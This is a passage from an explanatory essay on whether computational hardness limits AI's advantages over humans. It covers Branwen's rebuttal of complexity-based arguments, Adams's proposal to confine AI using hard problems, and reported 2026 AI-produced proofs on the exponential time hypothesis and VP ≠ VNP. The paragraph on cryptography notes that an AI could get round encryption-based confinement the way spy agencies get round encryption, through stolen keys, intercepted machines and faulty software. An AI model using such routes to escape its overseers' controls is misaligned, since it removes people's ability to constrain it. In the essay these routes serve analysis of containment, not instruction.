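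5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

Approximation, averages and special cases already weaken the first two premises. Branwen adds that an agent can often change the problem. For example, if a warehouse robot is bad at finding its way, its owners can put markers on the floor.

Against the third, he points out that complexity classes ignore constant factors and that agents can acquire more hardware. How much this helps depends on the method. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power available for AI, allowing for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, it would grow by a factor of 10 billion. Brute-force search could then handle codes only 33 bits longer, and a method that takes 1.307^n steps could handle 86 more switches. A method that takes n² steps could handle problems 100,000 times as large.

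The fourth premise fails in many competitive settings. In 2016 the best chess program had a rating of about 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, had peaked at 2882. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94% per game. If we ignore draws, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Both players face the same enormous number of possible games, and neither plays perfectly.

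Small gains can also accumulate, contrary to premise 5. An investor who earns 1% more per year than everyone else ends up far ahead. Branwen notes that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's. Each additional neuron probably contributed less than the one before, but humans still came to dominate the planet. Software also has an advantage unrelated to complexity. A Go champion needs many years of training, but anyone with enough computers can copy a Go program in moments.

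Branwen shows convincingly that complexity theory alone doesn't keep AI's advantages small. That doesn't mean they will be large, and their size probably varies from task to task. No amount of intelligence can beat a careful opponent at noughts and crosses, or do better than chance at opening a lock that gives no clues to its combination. He concludes that setting limits on AI's advantages would take a much more detailed analysis, linking computing power to performance on particular tasks and then to the consequences of that performance.

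### Hardness as a limit on any mind

Keith Adams, who helped start the AI research laboratory FAIR in 2013, puts more weight on the limits. In *“Intelligence” is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026) argues that people who fear superintelligent AI rely on the word "intelligence", which has no mathematical definition, whereas complexity theorists can say exactly what makes a problem hard. Their results apply to every algorithm, however clever its inventor. He concludes that any AI faces hard problems, as we do, and that we could use them to confine it, as cryptographers use them to keep messages secret.

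He is right that no algorithm, however clever, can beat a proven lower bound. But he goes too far when he says that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence. Legg and Hutter's measure is a mathematical definition, and AIXI has the highest possible score on it by construction. It may be a poor definition, especially since it depends on the choice of programming language, but that is an objection to the definition they chose.

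Adams's examples of hard problems, such as planning the shortest round trip or packing a bag with the most valuable items, are NP-complete. He acknowledges that nobody has proved that P and NP differ, though he says all serious researchers on the question believe they do. Even if they do differ, that limits only exact answers in the worst case. Branwen quotes Aaronson's remark that robots could defeat humanity without solving all NP problems quickly, as long as their imperfect methods were better than ours.

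Cryptography uses problems that seem hard in almost every instance, so Adams's proposal to confine AI makes more sense there. Good encryption could keep an AI from reading a file. But attackers usually get secrets without solving the hard problem. Branwen lists many ways the US National Security Agency has done this, including intercepting computers in the post, stealing keys and exploiting faulty software. An AI could try the same methods, so a hard problem confines it only if every easier route is also closed.

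### Hard mathematics and a fallen conjecture

AI systems have recently proved some difficult mathematical statements, including, according to Genewein and colleagues, a result about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a given length is NP-complete. So if P and NP differ, every fast method for this task fails on some statements, though these may not include many that mathematicians care about. Success on selected problems is therefore compatible with the worst-case result. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* similarly notes that finding the shortest tour of 24,978 places in Sweden, which researchers had done by 2004, is different from finding a fast algorithm for every map.

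Some of the new results are about worst cases themselves. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, published proofs by their models that the exponential time hypothesis is false. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

for k-SAT with n switches and any fixed k. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, which the hypothesis rules out. If the proofs are right, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is false too.

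According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI said it had used Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, to check its proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams agreed to lead an outside review but warned that taking part did not mean they certified the proof. In November, Brunner and colleagues treated the hypothesis as refuted, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) still referred to preprints that "claim to refute" it.

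The saving appears very slowly as the number of switches, n, grows. If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore the constant, the exponent is n times log log n / √(log n). That fraction is 1 for 65,536 switches, so there is no saving, and it is still 0.66 for 2^100 switches. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates, for a family of algorithms of this type, that none beats the best older method on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 switches, which is far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

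Brunner and colleagues propose returning to an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. It rules out running times such as 2^(n^0.99) for 3-SAT, and the new algorithms are slower than that for large n, so they don't contradict it. Under this conjecture, most of the limits that researchers derived from the exponential time hypothesis still hold in a slightly weaker form. For example, when finding the shortest tour of n points on a flat map, the exponential time hypothesis ruled out any exponent that grows more slowly than √n, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out n^0.49.

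The original argument about look-up tables and exhaustive search assumes that optimal behaviour requires exponential resources, an assumption that now has less support. If the proofs are correct, 3-SAT doesn't need exponential time in the strict sense, though no polynomial-time method is known and the new method is useless in practice. Decades of failed attempts would then have been poor evidence of what is possible, as they were for linear programming. Adams relies on the same kind of evidence for P ≠ NP, although the new algorithms are far from polynomial and don't contradict that conjecture.

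AI systems have also produced claimed proofs of new limits. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs in November 2026 of Valiant's 1979 conjecture that some families of polynomials are easy to define but can't be computed with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. Software has checked Anthropic's proof, but there was no record of a full review by independent mathematicians when the article appeared. The conjecture is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but proving it would not settle whether P ≠ NP.
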